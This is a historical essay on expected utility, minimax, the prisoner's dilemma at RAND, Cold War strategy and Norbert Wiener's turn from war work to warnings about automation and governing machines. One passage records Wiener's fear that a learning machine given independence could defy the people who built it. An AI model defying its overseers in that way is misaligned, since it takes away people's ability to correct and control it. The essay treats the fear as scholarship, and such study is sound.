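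The axiom about the middle outcome sounds harmless when little is at stake, but it also applies when the worst outcome is death. It then implies that someone who prefers ten pounds to five, and five pounds to dying, will accept some tiny risk of death for the extra five pounds. Many people find that repellent when they see it written down, though most of them would accept the small risk of being killed crossing a road to save the same amount.

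Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. To calculate this, she multiplies the utility (u) of each possible outcome by its probability (p) and adds up the results:

Expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A hypothetical manager of a dye works can keep her present process, worth 80 to her, or try a new one. The new process would be worth 100 if it worked and nothing if it failed, and it has a 0.9 chance of working. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, so she should switch.

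But the new process also fouls the river that a village drinks from, whether or not the dye comes out right. The manager would rate this harm at 50 if she thought about it. Counting it takes 50 off both outcomes, and the expected utility of the new process falls to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−50) = 40, half the value of the old one. Because the new process was ahead by only 10, even an uncertain harm of 50 would reverse the choice if its probability were above 0.2.

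The arithmetic was correct both times. The axioms only require the manager's preferences to be consistent. She could satisfy every axiom while giving the villagers no weight at all or more weight than her own profits. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2018) makes this point against the common belief that the theory is only about selfish people. Utilities reflect whatever a person values, so the theory can describe a saint as well as a miser.

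A defender of the theory would add that utilities should cover everything a person cares about, so a manager who forgets the river has misused the theory. That is a fair reply, but the theory doesn't help her notice the omission. Maximising expected utility becomes coldly rational when someone leaves something they care about off the list of outcomes. This matters in later arguments about AI, where a machine may be maximising expected utility using a list that someone else wrote.

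### Minimax

Von Neumann had proved the central theorem of game theory in 1928. It concerns zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a smuggler can take the coast road or the mountain road, and a customs officer can watch only one. The coast road is quicker and pays better.

| Smuggler's gain | Officer watches the coast | Officer watches the mountains |
|---|---|---|
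| Smuggler takes the coast road | 0 | 6 |
| Smuggler takes the mountain road | 3 | 0 |

If the smuggler always takes the better road, the officer will learn to wait for him there. His best strategy is to choose at random, taking the coast road on one trip in three. If the officer watches the coast, the smuggler gains ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 3 = 2 on average. If the officer watches the mountains, he gains ⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 0, which is also 2. The officer can hold him to that average by watching the coast on two days in three, and neither can do better against a competent opponent.

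The name "minimax" describes the officer's aim, which is to minimise the maximum that the smuggler can gain. Von Neumann showed that every two-player zero-sum game with a limited number of options has a solution like this, provided the players can choose at random.

Each player prepares for an opponent who will find and exploit any weakness. That assumption makes sense in poker but is harsh when applied to a neighbour or a foreign government. Wiener objected in 1948 that few people are so intelligent or so ruthless. An essay on Bunk, a website about American history, describes game theory as treating every human situation as one where a "sly rival must lose for you to win". That description fits the smuggler and the officer but not the whole of the 1944 book, much of which is about how three or more players form alliances.

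Even specialists could fall into the habit of seeing conflict as zero-sum. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of nuclear strategy and arms control who admitted to learning something basic from the book. The scholar had known that enemies can have common interests, but he had supposed that these were separate from the conflict and had not seen that both could belong to a single game.

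### The prisoner's dilemma at RAND

The best-known game of this mixed kind came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The magazine American Heritage traces RAND's methods to the Second World War, when scientists worked out the most efficient ways to use new weapons such as radar and long-range rockets.

In 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists, though it is less certain that he named the game.

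In a common version of the story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever his partner does. If his partner stays silent, he goes free instead of serving a year, and if his partner confesses, he serves five years instead of ten. So both confess and serve five years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

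Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether real people would play this way, so they had two colleagues play the game 100 times in a row. The players were Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, who ran RAND's mathematics division. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives the payoffs, which were in cents and favoured one player. Cooperating here means making the choice that is better for the pair, like staying silent, and defecting means making the other choice.

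| Alchian's payoff, Williams's payoff | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Each man always earned more in a single round by defecting. Even so, Alchian cooperated in 68 of the 100 rounds and Williams in 78, and they both cooperated in 60. Alchian finished with 40 cents and Williams with 65. If both had defected in every round, Alchian would have won nothing and Williams 50 cents.

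According to an Econlib account (2013), Williams tried to cooperate first, Alchian was slow to respond, and their cooperation broke down just before the end. The late breakdown makes sense because cooperating in one round can encourage the other player to cooperate in the next, and no round follows the 100th.

The mathematician John Nash took this reasoning much further. He had recently defined what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing his own choice alone. If both players will defect in round 100 whatever happens, cooperating in round 99 brings no later reward, so they should defect there too. The same argument applies to round 98, and so on back to the start. Nash told Flood that defecting every time was still the only equilibrium, but also that 100 linked rounds made one long game and were a poor test of a game meant to be played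 once. Econlib repeats a story that Nash turned away from game theory because the result upset him so much, but this is hard to believe, since he went on publishing about games for several years and helped run experiments.

One pair of colleagues playing for pennies is too small a sample to show how people in general behave. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, reported on six experiments and suggested that game theorists add a "split-the-difference principle" to predict what people would pay each other in an ordinary bargain. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, noted that other recent experiments had found little cooperation. He described techniques that produced more of it, and attributed the conflicting results mostly to differences in method between economists and psychologists.

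The dilemma arises because each man's payoffs leave out the other's loss, not because either player is cruel. If Alchian had valued Williams's cents as much as his own, he would have done best to cooperate whatever Williams did, and the same is true of Williams. Both would have been just as rational as they were when each counted only his own payoff.

### Who heard von Neumann call for war?

Von Neumann's politics helped make his theory seem cold. In a remark that writers still repeat, he said of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He added that if someone proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

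The remark comes from Blair's *Passing of a Great Mind* (1957), an obituary published in Life magazine 17 days after von Neumann died on 8 February. Blair dates the remark to 1950 but does not say who heard it. Later writers have made the source look more reliable than it is. A notice in American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* dates Life's quotation to 1950, which would mean it was printed seven years earlier, when von Neumann could have read it and objected.

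There is little doubt about his general view, though. He told the senators considering his appointment to the Atomic Energy Commission that he was much more militaristic than most people. Blair, who admired him, wrote that after the war he had urged the United States to build stronger atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. The exact words are weaker evidence, and may have been a joke that became harsher as people repeated it.

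Preventive war is an attack meant to forestall a war that the attacker expects later. It was a respectable subject in 1950, when Time's *Background For War* set out the case for and against it. The case for it was that America's lead in atomic weapons would never be greater, and that a few hundred Soviet bombs would soon be enough to destroy American industry. The historian Gian Gentile found that the idea spread widely after 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of striking first. The economist Alexander Field writes in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur* (2014) that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered preventive war, but neither would approve an unprovoked attack.

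Field thinks von Neumann's opinion followed from game theory. On this account, von Neumann saw the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma between two self-interested players, in which attack is the better choice whatever the other side does. If so, deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, worked only because real leaders were not the players the theory describes.

Zagare rejects nearly all of this. He quotes William Poundstone, whose book on the prisoner's dilemma is Field's source, as saying that von Neumann probably did not see the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Poundstone thought a zero-sum game more likely. Zagare also points out that moving first gives no advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. If one side attacks and the other can see it and respond, the result is a war that both like less than peace, so neither has a reason to prefer attacking at one o'clock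 to attacking at five.

Zagare's argument is stronger, because Blair's obituary describes different reasoning. According to Blair, von Neumann had "coldly reasoned" that the world had become too small for independent nations. He concluded that world government was inevitable but could not come while the Soviet Union dominated half the globe. He said that with the Russians it was a question of when and not whether.

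That is a forecast, and most of the conclusion depends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking now would do 20 units of harm and fighting a better-armed enemy later would do 100. If the later war is certain, waiting does 100 units of harm and the attack looks prudent. If the chance of a later war is one in ten, waiting does 10 units of harm on average and the attack is the worse choice. Someone who is sure that war is coming has ruled out lasting peace before doing any arithmetic. The figure of 20 also depends on whether it includes Russian deaths.

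### Kahn and Newman

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at RAND, published his calculations in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a book of more than 600 pages about how a nuclear war might start, how the United States might fight it and what would be left afterwards. One table pairs possible American death tolls, from 2 million to 160 million, with the time the economy would need to recover, from one year to a hundred. Kahn called these outcomes tragic but distinguishable.

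Kahn's argument depends on the word "distinguishable". If some nuclear wars would kill 150 million fewer people than others, then building shelters, protecting food supplies and trying to stop a war after the first bombs have fallen could matter more than almost anything else a government does. These measures would be pointless if every nuclear war were equally the end of the world. Kahn thought people refused to compare nuclear wars because the comparison was unpleasant.

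His manner made him easy to dislike. An opinion article on Common Dreams quotes some of his best-known passages, including his claim that nuclear war "would not preclude normal and happy lives" for most survivors and their descendants. He expected radiation to cause more genetic disease for generations, but observed that people already live with such disease. He also wrote that war is terrible "but so is peace", and treated the difference as one of degree.

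The mathematician and writer James Newman reviewed the book in Scientific American in 1961. He began by asking whether there was really a Herman Kahn, since nobody could think or write like this, and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn offered the magazine a reply about thinking about the unthinkable. The editor, Dennis Flanagan, turned it down, saying that it would be more profitable to think about the thinkable, and Kahn used the phrase as the title of his next book. (He was also one of the models for the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove*.)

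Newman's review does not show that Kahn's comparisons were wrong. Hospitals also estimate deaths when they plan for a disaster, and nobody accuses their planners of wanting the disaster. A better objection is that the figures in Kahn's table look much more certain than they were, since nobody had seen an economy recover from the loss of 80 million people. Leaders who took comfort from such estimates might also run risks they would otherwise have avoided, and Kahn's calculation did not include this effect of publishing it.

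### Rules in place of judgment

Fifty years later, Paul Erickson and five other scholars named this style of thought "Cold War rationality" in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013). They describe it as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical", and trace it from the end of the Second World War to the early 1980s. An older idea of reason had included judgment, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and when a rule should not apply. Many Cold War thinkers hoped to do without judgment. They wanted rules so exact that any person or computer following them would reach the same answer.

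A war game that RAND's mathematicians designed in 1954 fits this description closely. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs it from RAND's archives. Players jointly managed nineteen countries, trading five commodities, making alliances and deploying forces. The philosopher Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgment to go only into the rules. He said that a player acts as "something like an analogue computer", taking in stimuli and producing strategic decisions.

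The rules set fixed losses for a hydrogen-bomb attack. In one case, the target lost 50 percent of its capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its forces. A quarter of its remaining effective population also had to do emergency work the next year. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other almost at once, and a third player, representing an artificial Middle East, then occupied them both. The last round also ended in atomic war.

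RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous and made a rival game, in which people who knew a country's history and politics acted for its government. No player ever used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison, who later wrote about the game, remembered "a sense of crushing responsibility" and noticed that players who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the governments they had criticised.

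*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* concludes that realism restrained the players by engaging their emotions. That may be right, but the comparison cannot prove it. The games differed in rules as well as mood, there were few rounds, and the mathematicians' players may have dropped bombs to test the rules. Helmer also replied to the social scientists that he had never aimed for detailed realism. Still, RAND produced both games, so it is hard to describe it as a single cold mind. One analyst there, Jim Lipp, estimated that using a hydrogen bomb in Europe would kill nearly two million people at best. The figure almost made him vomit, and he asked to leave the project.

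The label "Cold War rationality" has a similar weakness, because it groups together men who shared a set of questions and some mathematics but did not all believe that rules could replace judgment. The publisher's description of Erickson's book names Herbert Simon, Schelling and Anatol Rapoport alongside Kahn and Morgenstern. Simon is famous for arguing that people lack the time and information to optimise, so they settle for what is good enough. Schelling wrote in 1960 that nobody could derive the principles of successful strategy by pure deduction, because how people behave in such games must be learned partly by observation. Rapoport spent years attacking the strategists.

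### The case for calm, and Rapoport's reply

Strategists defended their cold manner by arguing that a frightened government is more likely to start a war than a calm one. Schelling gave the example of a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he knows the householder thinks this.

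Two countries whose bombers sit unprotected on runways each have a reason to attack first, since the attacker may destroy the other's forces on the ground. One way to make both safer is to protect the bombers, so that neither country has to strike first to be able to strike at all. Outrage alone would probably not lead anyone to this odd conclusion. In the early 1950s, a RAND team under Albert Wohlstetter found that American bombers at overseas bases were dangerously exposed, and helped persuade the Air Force to change its plans. Wohlstetter admitted that spending years thinking professionally about such disasters might make a man callous, but he held that the work "as a whole is nonetheless humane".

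That claim is hard to test. No nuclear war happened, but good analysis, good luck or ordinary caution among leaders who had not read RAND's work could explain that. In a 1985 interview discussed in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Wohlstetter also suggested that he had never really believed a Soviet nuclear attack was likely. If so, his sober public warnings about the danger did not match his private estimate of it.

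Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan who worked on game theory himself, objected to how strategists used it. His main attack, *Strategy and Conscience*, appeared in 1964. An insurance company can estimate the chance of a house fire because it has records of thousands of fires. Strategists had no records of nuclear wars between great powers, so the probabilities in their calculations were opinions expressed as numbers. The utilities were a more serious problem, because somebody had to decide how many lives a political aim was worth, and readers could easily mistake that moral decision for a technical one.

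Rapoport also thought that strategists had missed the main lesson of the prisoner's dilemma. If each player asks "What is best for me?", the correct answer is to defect, but two players who both defect do worse than if they had cooperated. They can avoid this only by asking a different question, such as what would happen if both behaved the same way, and this takes some trust or conscience. A strategist who assumes from the start that the other side is a permanent enemy has ruled that question out, and his preparations may help to keep the two sides enemies.

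Wohlstetter said in 1991 that the popular picture of RAND scientists using game theory to decide the fate of the world was "a vast exaggeration". He had a point, because the bomber study relied more on maps, flying distances and repair times than on any theorem. But this answers only part of Rapoport's complaint. An analyst can leave the enemy's dead out of a calculation, or treat a guess as a probability, without using game theory.

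## How did Norbert Wiener's war work turn into a warning?

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, spent much of the Second World War trying to predict what an enemy pilot would do in the next 20 seconds. On 20 September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, and asked for "some corner of activity" in which he could be useful (Galison 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He and an engineer, Julian Bigelow, then designed a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The device never went into service, but Wiener's work on it led him to a theory of purpose. After Hiroshima, he began to regret having done war work at all.

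### Predicting a pilot

An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber. In that time a plane flying at 100 metres a second could cover two kilometres, so the gunner had to aim well ahead of it. He could work out where to aim with simple geometry if the pilot flew straight, but if the pilot swerved from side to side, the gunner had to guess the next swerve.

Wiener treated the swerves as a statistical pattern. Najafi and Galison (2003), in an interview also called *The Ontology of the Enemy*, describe his plan to follow the plane by radar. The machine would measure the plane's movements over the last few tens of seconds and use their pattern to estimate where it would be when the shell arrived. The machine would start with no data on each new plane and learn only from that plane's run.

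The method works only if a plane's position now is a good guide to its position a little later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomber weaves around its average course, typically straying about 100 metres to either side, and is now 100 metres to the right. The correlation between its present and later positions is 1 if the first fixes the second exactly and 0 if it is no guide. If the correlation over two seconds is 0.9, the best estimate is that the plane will be 0.9 × 100 = 90 metres to the right, with a typical error of 100 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44 metres. Over 20 seconds the correlation might be only 0.1. The best estimate is then 10 metres to the right, with a typical error of over 99 metres, which is hardly better than ignoring the weaving.

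Wiener's real method used many past positions, weighted to minimize the average squared error. This improves the estimate, but no weights help once past positions no longer predict future ones.

Wiener and Bigelow had no German pilots to study, so they simulated their flying. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes Wiener in a darkened MIT classroom in 1942, where one spot of light moved automatically and a person steered a second spot to follow it. The person's overshoots and corrections stood in for a pilot's evasive flying. Wiener found that a record of one person's movements was little help in predicting another's.

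On 1 July 1942 Warren Weaver and George Stibitz, two scientists supervising the work, came to see the predictor. Stibitz's notes on the visit appear in passages of Galison's article copied onto the annotation site Hypothesis (2022). He thought the machine accomplished "miracles" and that its behaviour when predicting one second ahead was "positively uncanny". Weaver threatened to bring a hacksaw next time and cut through the table legs to look for hidden wires. But the machine could predict at most two seconds ahead, and Weaver was not yet convinced that the miracle was useful.

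Wiener recommended putting off further research until after the war. He thought the only hope of improvement was to analyse tens or hundreds of recorded flights, which would have tied up the country's computing machines for a benefit too distant to matter. He suggested three possible reasons for the failure: poor tracking, only about ten seconds of usable flight data, and the pilot's freedom to change course while the shell was in the air. He was convinced the last was the main one. The Army relied on a simpler predictor from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which assumed that the plane would hold its course.

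Wiener took the failure badly. He wrote that he wished he had produced something "to kill a few of the enemy" instead of merely showing how not to try. He did not begin as a pacifist, which is useful context for his later statements.

### When does a machine have a purpose?

While the predictor was still secret, Wiener and Bigelow worked out its philosophical side with Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), they proposed to study animals and machines in the same way, by looking at their inputs and outputs and ignoring what is inside. They called an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as "directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else.

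A roulette wheel has no purpose in this sense. Neither does a clock, although the clockmaker had one, because the hands are not moving towards any final state. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose. Signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, and it steers so as to reduce the error, which makes it a case of feedback. (Engineers call this kind "negative" feedback, because the correction works against the error.)

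Rosenblueth and colleagues then ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it takes. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. A person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict both the target's path and the stone's. They suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly because they can manage more layers of prediction at once. Wiener's predictor would have fitted into this ranking, but they did not mention it.

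Rosenblueth and colleagues took their most persuasive example from medicine. A machine that corrects its errors too strongly overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, until it misses its target. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, have a similar problem. They seem normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Reasoning from the behavior of machines, Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback.

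Philosophers were less impressed with the definition. In 1950 Richard Taylor, of Brown University, pointed out that it seems to cover far too much. If a clock runs for years and then breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, an observer can interpret midnight as its goal. If a brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by, an observer can interpret the passer-by as the brick's goal. Taylor also gave the example of a missile that slides along a taut wire and reaches its target as surely as a guided one does.

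Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that a roulette wheel with a weight on its rim is purposeful but passive, whereas a guided missile actively corrects itself. They added that people and machines do not differ as objects of scientific enquiry. The reply shows why they cared about feedback, but they could no longer claim to have captured the ordinary meaning of "purpose", since few people would say that a weighted roulette wheel has a purpose.

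The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas raised a more basic objection in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). He argued that Wiener and his colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the crew who fired it, but has nothing at stake. An animal has to eat to stay alive, so food matters to it. Jonas thought that something that senses and steers has no purpose of its own unless it also needs or wants something.

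The patient with the glass of water seems to support Jonas, because his feedback fails but he wants the drink as much as ever. Jonas was probably right about what people mean by having a purpose. But Wiener's later warnings do not depend on whether he was. A torpedo that steers towards propeller noise will also steer towards a friendly ship, and the crew is in the same danger whether or not the torpedo wants to hit them.

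### Galison's mechanical enemy

Galison thinks the theory continued to reflect its origins in aiming guns at bombers. Allied propaganda often presented the Japanese as subhuman, and a bomber crew could forget the people several miles below them. Wiener, by contrast, pictured the enemy pilot as a calculating opponent merged with his aircraft, who could be known only through his movements. If a plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the predictor would treat the motion the same way whether the pilot, a design fault or the wind caused it.

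The Allied gunner also took time to react and to turn the gun, so Wiener soon modelled him as another self-correcting device. He then extended this approach to the body and the mind. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring began listing mental functions, initially fourteen, for Wiener to reproduce in electrical circuits. Galison compares the pilot in Wiener's theory to the players in von Neumann's game theory. The comparison is awkward for Wiener, who objected that real people are seldom like those players.

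Other historians give more weight to sources outside the war. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, agrees that the 1943 paper grew out of the predictor, but notes that engineers had used negative feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. He credits Rosenblueth's physiology with the idea of treating machines, animals and people alike. Geoghegan (2012), in *The Cybernetic Apparatus*, traces programmes for cybernetics to nineteenth-century political ideals. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who took part in the movement, remembered that it began when physiology met communication engineering. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, he says that what mattered in both organisms and machines was the information going round a closed circuit.

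Galison responds to the point about governors by arguing that household thermostats could never have launched a new age, whereas weapons could. He has a good case for the early 1940s, when he can trace Wiener's thinking step by step from the pilot to the gunner to the nervous system. Thousands of engineers also came out of the war with experience of self-correcting devices, which helps to explain why the idea of feedback spread so quickly. Galison concedes that the idea later outgrew its military origins, noting that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used it to study society rather than for weapons.

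Galison's boldest claim, that Wiener's whole picture of nature extended the duel between bomber and gun, is harder to accept because Wiener distinguished between two kinds of devil. One is cunning and changes his tactics to deceive his opponent, while the other is only confusion and has no plan. Wiener held that scientists face the second kind, and that anyone who treats nature as a scheming enemy wastes effort on "shadow-boxing with ghosts". He even thought that a soldier's training makes a man less fit for the best scientific work.

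### The refusal of 1947

Wiener changed his mind about war work after the atomic bomb. In a letter quoted on Hypothesis, he described "an acute attack of conscience" at having contributed to a larger body of war work that others were using in ways he disapproved of and could not control. He considered giving up science because he knew of no way to publish his results without making them available to whoever was most powerful.

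A scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He accepted that scholars normally give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made this custom unsafe, because giving out information was no longer "a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted with it.

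Wiener realised that he was censoring himself while complaining that military secrecy would destroy science. He replied that he would not accept censorship in which he had no part. He knew that the company could get the paper from the government, so his refusal was largely symbolic. He welcomed the chance to raise the question publicly, and promised not to publish any future work that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

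Some of the letter's claims now look wrong. Wiener claimed that guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect no one at home, but armies soon had guided missiles for shooting down aircraft, the task he had worked on. He also thought it practically certain that any weapon people knew how to build would be used, but no country has fired a nuclear missile in war. His argument about responsibility doesn't depend on either prediction.

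Fenwick (1947), writing in the socialist paper Labor Action, called Wiener's letter the credo of "an honest and courageous man". Fenwick was more critical the following month in *Pure Science*. He still thought the refusal honourable, but wrote that it was of limited use and that people with lower moral standards than Wiener's had attacked it with more consistent logic. Albert Einstein thought Wiener's stand exemplary. According to Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), most of Wiener's scientific colleagues were offended or embarrassed by it and took him seriously only as a mathematician.

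### "The world of Belsen and Hiroshima"

By then cybernetics was too widely known for anyone to withhold it the way one man could withhold a paper. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) gave this name to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and explained in part of the introduction why the field made him uneasy. A publisher of extracts has since reprinted the passage as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948).

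Wiener writes there that he and his colleagues can only hand the new science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima" (Belsen was a Nazi concentration camp). They cannot suppress it, he argues, because others would develop it, and withdrawing would leave the work to the most irresponsible engineers. The most they can do is help the public understand what is happening and keep their own research to fields such as physiology, far from war and exploitation. Some of his colleagues hope that a better understanding of people and society will outweigh the power the new machines give the unscrupulous. Wiener calls this "a very slight hope".

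Wiener's view that suppressing the work only hands it to worse people seems to conflict with his letter about missiles, in which he refused to share a paper. But he described the refusal as a way to shift opinion, not to stop the missile, which makes the two positions consistent.

*Cybernetics* discusses unemployment at greater length than any other danger. Wiener argued that a fast computer could act as the nervous system of an automatic factory, with thermometers and photoelectric cells as its senses and motors as its muscles. He expected such factories as soon as people put as much effort into them as they had into wartime radar. The first industrial revolution had devalued manual labor, since no one can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and Wiener thought a second would devalue the human brain, at least for routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators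 might still find work, but a person of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

Wiener was more concerned with who would judge the machines, and by what measure, than with how many jobs they would destroy, which economists had argued about in the 1930s. He admitted that he did not know whether freeing people from disagreeable work would be good for them, but he was sure that nobody should settle the question by counting the money saved. A factory owner who did so would be coldly rational, since his calculation would leave out the people he dismissed. Wiener proposed a society based on values "other than buying or selling", but gave few details of how it would work.

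Wiener tried to warn the people who stood to lose most. He approached one or two senior figures in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), an American federation of trade unions, who gave him an intelligent and sympathetic hearing, but neither he nor they got any further. Wiener blamed the unions' practice of choosing officials from the shop floor, who knew a great deal about wages and disputes but had never had the chance to study larger economic questions. In 1949 he also wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, he also met business managers and policy makers to discuss rules that might limit the harm from automatic factories.

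According to *Norbert Wiener*, a notice on the archive site Monoskop (dusan, 2013), Lester Markel of the New York Times asked Wiener that year to describe "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". Markel was dissatisfied with the first draft and Wiener rewrote it, but the newspaper never printed the essay, "The Machine Age". Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar researching the philosopher Karl Popper, found it in the MIT archives in December 2012. In the essay Wiener warned that any independence people give a learning machine could also let it defy them. This is one of his clearest early statements of that fear, but it cannot have influenced the newspaper's readers.

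### Dubarle's governing machine

Readers of *Cybernetics* saw dangers that Wiener had not spelled out. On 28 December 1948, the French newspaper *Le Monde* published a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, who wondered whether a machine might one day run a state. Wiener quoted it at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his book for the general public.

Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information about production, markets and the average psychology of the population. It would then calculate how events were likely to develop and which decision would be most favourable. He expected it to produce probabilities, as the anti-aircraft predictor did, rather than certainties. Drawing on von Neumann, he compared politics to a game with many players. The machine would make the state the best-informed player at every level, so the state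 could beat any other player by offering a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation, without any violence from outside the game.

Dubarle did not think this would happen soon. The amount of information was part of the problem, but he worried more about whether the predictions would hold. Unlike the fixed rules of chess, the rules of politics are incomplete and change as people react to recent events. His example was the 1948 American presidential election, in which the Gallup Poll had picked the wrong winner. Merton's self-defeating predictions are a related problem.

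Dubarle saw only two ways to make the game stable enough to calculate. Either a skilled player keeps most people ignorant, or people have enough goodwill to hand their decisions to a few. In both cases, people become easier to predict. He feared a world state that kept the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice, and called this "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". He also recommended that the cyberneticists bring in some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

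Wiener agreed with much of this, but he didn't think the machine itself was the threat, because it was far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. He feared that some group of people would use such machines to control everyone else. He also thought that leaders might control people without machines, by governing with methods as narrow and as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them.

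He believed this had already begun. American government agencies were applying game theory to military planning, and he saw signs that the Russians were studying it too, along with how opponents grow tired. In his view, officials on both sides of the Cold War were following a mechanical technique and so acting as a sort of governing machine. Wiener's evidence was thin, and he said himself that he had inferred the Russian part more from deeds than from words. Strategists also used game theory less than outsiders supposed, as RAND's bomber study showed. His description fits better as a warning about a habit of mind than as an account of how either government made decisions.

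Wiener thought Americans had plenty of know-how but lacked "know-what", his word for deciding what their purposes should be. He told a story about a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but was interested only in the mechanism, not the music. Wiener could forgive this attitude in a schoolboy, but less easily in someone helping to shape the country's future.

### Machines of flesh and blood

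Near the end of the same discussion, Wiener extended the word "machine" to organisations. When people work in an organisation as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it makes little difference that they are made of flesh and blood, because anything used as part of a machine is part of it. His examples were government bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. A company that hands its decisions to a rigid procedure will get wrong answers to badly chosen questions, whether clerks or vacuum tubes carry it out.

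The comparison follows from the 1943 paper, in which he and his colleagues classified things by their behaviour, regardless of what they were made of. It also gives a practical reason for objecting to certain organisations. Heims quotes the first edition's attack on arrangements in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal Wiener attributed to fascists and to strong men in business and government. Such an organisation has no feedback, so a manager will keep giving an order that is wrecking the boilers if the foreman cannot report the damage.

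Still, people don't reliably act as cogs. Clerks can lose a file on purpose, soldiers can refuse to fire, and Wiener himself, who had worked for the American war effort, refused when someone asked him for a missile paper. He would probably have accepted this objection, since he was protesting against treating people as parts, not claiming that they can never be anything else. The protest was most direct in the 1950 edition. Heims says that in the 1954 revision Wiener made the book's framework more philosophical and less political, and softened some of its bluntest remarks. Writers on AI later made similar comparisons between machines and institutions.

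### "Our own stupidities"

In the early 1950s, Wiener was fairly calm about the machines themselves. In a 1952 paper he wrote that a machine is much less complex than a human body, and that its dangers are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. He thought the machine age could be one of great prosperity and culture, as long as people put human beings ahead of their means of production.

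The quotation comes from Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Arthur Samuel was a computer scientist known for a program that learned to play draughts, and he had disputed Wiener's later, darker views in print in 1960. He praised the 1952 paper as level-headed, but wrote that Wiener afterwards developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel noted that the automatic factory Wiener had expected was still not fully realised by 1981, and he considered most of Wiener's fears unjustified.

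But Samuel also explained that Wiener had been so calm because he believed computers would always be severely limited, since their parts took up so much more space than brain cells. Samuel pointed out that engineers were by then promising a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. If Wiener was confident that machines had no will of their own because they were crude, better hardware weakened his case. His remark about stupidity did not depend on hardware, because people can build a badly chosen purpose into a machine of any size.

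## Can a machine do harm by doing exactly what it was told?

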